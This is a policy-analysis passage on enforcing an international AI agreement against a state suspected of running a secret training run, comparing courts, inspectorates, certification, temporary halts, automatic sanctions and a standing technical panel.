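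A court could still rule against a great power if its judges were in place and the agreement did not let a state define its own security needs. The complainants would then have to decide whether to retaliate against a country whose chips or models they use. An inspectorate's board could also find a great power in violation, but the accused state would veto UN sanctions. That state might not even be obliged to admit inspectors. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept IAEA safeguards voluntarily, at civilian sites they offer, and leading AI states might want a similar exemption.

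Certification would depend on the voting rule and on whether importers were willing to keep their own ban. Under the draft treaty, the accused could block both the inspection and the finding. The other power could still respond based on its own intelligence, but the remaining members would have no official account of who had broken the agreement.

None of the four designs can reliably punish a great power. The court and the inspectorate do somewhat better because they can publish a finding that the accused cannot veto. A finding can help allies and domestic critics put pressure on a government, although Iran's experience suggests a determined government can withstand the pressure for a long time.

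### If the accused is innocent

Suppose instead that the chips serve customers. The state declared them, but the register still lists them at the address of a previous owner, which went bankrupt. The employee saw engineers making a small, permitted update to a model and mistook it for a new training run.

In a court, the complainant would have to prove its case, and the accused state could keep trading until it lost. This would protect the state well against a wrongful penalty, but it might remain under suspicion for more than a year. An inspectorate could clear the state within days if the state had kept its logs and let inspectors into the building. Clearing a state this way would be harder if it had a military secret at the site or feared an attack. An honest state with nothing to hide would therefore do best under the inspectorate, while one with a legitimate secret would probably prefer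 the court.

Certification is riskier because a state must regain the confidence of every market it has lost, which can take years, as Thailand's airlines found.

The draft treaty offers a fast inspection but no independent judge or appeal, and a party with "credible evidence" could attack before inspectors arrived. Its whistleblower rules protect anyone who gives credible information in good faith and make retaliation a breach in itself, so the honest state could violate the treaty by dismissing the employee for a false accusation. The protection is still worth having, since few people would report anything if they could lose their job over a mistake, but the state needs to know about this rule before it reacts.

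### Proposals that combine the two models

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes the combination of inspection and technical assistance from the IAEA, and rule-based dispute settlement from the WTO. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. They say AI governance cannot simply copy either institution, because AI changes faster and its risks are harder to define. They want a system centred on the UN, partly because only seven of its 193 members had taken part in all seven of the main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none.

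Their most relevant proposal for the hypothetical case is an emergency mechanism that would let countries quickly suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or halt a dangerous deployment once somebody had identified a potentially catastrophic risk. This addresses the right problem, but the chapter that proposes it leaves open who would identify the risk and what evidence they would need. If the decision went to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members could veto it. The conference also proposes joint tests of advanced models, which would help only after a developer had submitted a model.

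The paper is too generous in crediting the WTO with efficient dispute resolution, since the Appellate Body is blocked. Elsewhere it acknowledges that major countries can dominate or abandon international commitments. An AI institution that borrowed the WTO's procedure would also have to solve that problem.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer wants the European Union to start an organisation of states, companies, researchers and civil society groups that deals only with catastrophic risks. A rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours. States could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement, and those affected could appeal.

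The sanction would work through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), the connections through which outside software uses a model on its developer's servers. Developers would register the APIs of high-risk models, and the organisation could remove violators from the register and revoke their access keys. A secret training run needs no public API, so the sanction would not stop the run in this case, but the register could help test the state's excuse. If 20,000 chips were serving a high-risk model to outside customers, those customers should have been reaching it through a registered API. The threat of removal would also matter later to a company that wanted to sell access to the new model. Bayer recognises that private systems and unregistered APIs could escape control, and a government that trained a model for its own use would lose nothing by staying off the register.

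### Four repairs and their costs

#### Separating inspectors from judges

Inspectors could report the facts, independent judges could decide whether they amounted to a breach, and governments could then choose the response. This would help an innocent state most, because the officials who doubted its account would not also rule on it. It would also give a finding against a guilty one more authority than a vote among governments would.

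A hearing would delay the ruling and could expose secret evidence. Even a ten-day hearing would last almost three times as long as the training run. The accused would want to see the evidence, including the employee's name and the source of the power data, and a government might drop the case to protect its source. British courts sometimes appoint security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to examine secret evidence on behalf of the person it concerns. But they usually cannot discuss it with that person afterwards, so they may miss an innocent explanation, such as an old address in a register.

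#### Temporary halts

WTO panels cannot order a government to suspend a measure while they hear a case. The International Court of Justice can, and in March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine applied. Russia ignored the order. An AI institution could keep a judge on call to order a halt within hours, and hear the full case later. If the chips stopped after a day, the run would have reached about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still under the limit. Power data would show whether the operator had switched off 20 megawatts of equipment.

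An honest operator would lose income during a halt. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, stopping 20,000 of them costs about $960,000 a day, or $14.4 million for a 15-day case. Customers who relied on the service could lose more, and a rival might complain just to disrupt a competitor. The agreement could make complainants deposit money to cover the loss if their accusation failed, though a poor state with good evidence would need help to pay it. These losses seem tolerable for the sake of halting a dangerous run, if halts remain short and judges refuse weak requests.

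#### Sanctions that apply unless members vote them down

As with snapback, members would have to vote to stop a sanction. Whether a finding or only a complaint triggers the sanction matters a great deal. The table below uses the error rates of inspectors and judges from the example in the first section. It assumes that sanctions take effect nine times in ten when they are automatic and five times in ten when governments must vote for them.

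| What triggers the sanction | Chance that a cheat suffers it | Chance that an innocent state suffers it | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding, then a vote to impose it | 28% | 2% | 3.8 |
| A finding, unless members vote it down | 50% | 4% | 2.1 |
| A complaint alone, unless members vote it down | 72% | 36% | 2.8 |

Automatic sanctions therefore work best after a finding of violation. If a complaint alone triggers them, more violators are sanctioned, but so are far more innocent states, which weakens the reason to comply. Even after a finding, automatic sanctions would double the risk that an innocent state is punished, and states that fear hostile judges might not join. A voting rule also cannot make governments carry out a sanction. Russia and China, for example, did not enforce the UN sanctions on Iran after they returned.

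#### A standing technical panel

In the cotton case, two months passed between the panel's creation and the appointment of its members. A standing panel of AI specialists could start work at once. It could examine the logs, tell judges whether the power use was consistent with customer service, and say what remained uncertain.

Permanence also gives some protection against vetoes. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a temporary body, run jointly with the OPCW, to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The body blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to the organisation's own staff. A permanent body can still be slow. The new team's first report, on attacks in March 2017, came out in April 2020.

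An AI panel would have to keep experts available even when it had no cases. Independent experts may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and many suitable candidates would have worked for a company with an interest in the result. The panel would also need the same protection against vacancies as an AI court.

#### The hypothetical case with all four repairs

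A judge orders a halt on the first day. The technical panel studies the logs during the first week, and the judges rule by day 15. Sanctions begin a week later unless two thirds of the members object. The honest state resumes serving its customers after two weeks and recovers its losses from the complainant's deposit. The medium-sized cheat must stop the run or defy the order at a site that is visibly drawing power. It could still move the half-trained model to other hidden chips if it had them ready.

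If the accused were the United States or China, it could ignore the halt and refuse to hand over the logs. The judges could hold that refusal against it, and the sanctions would apply automatically, but customs officers and companies in the other member states would still have to enforce them.
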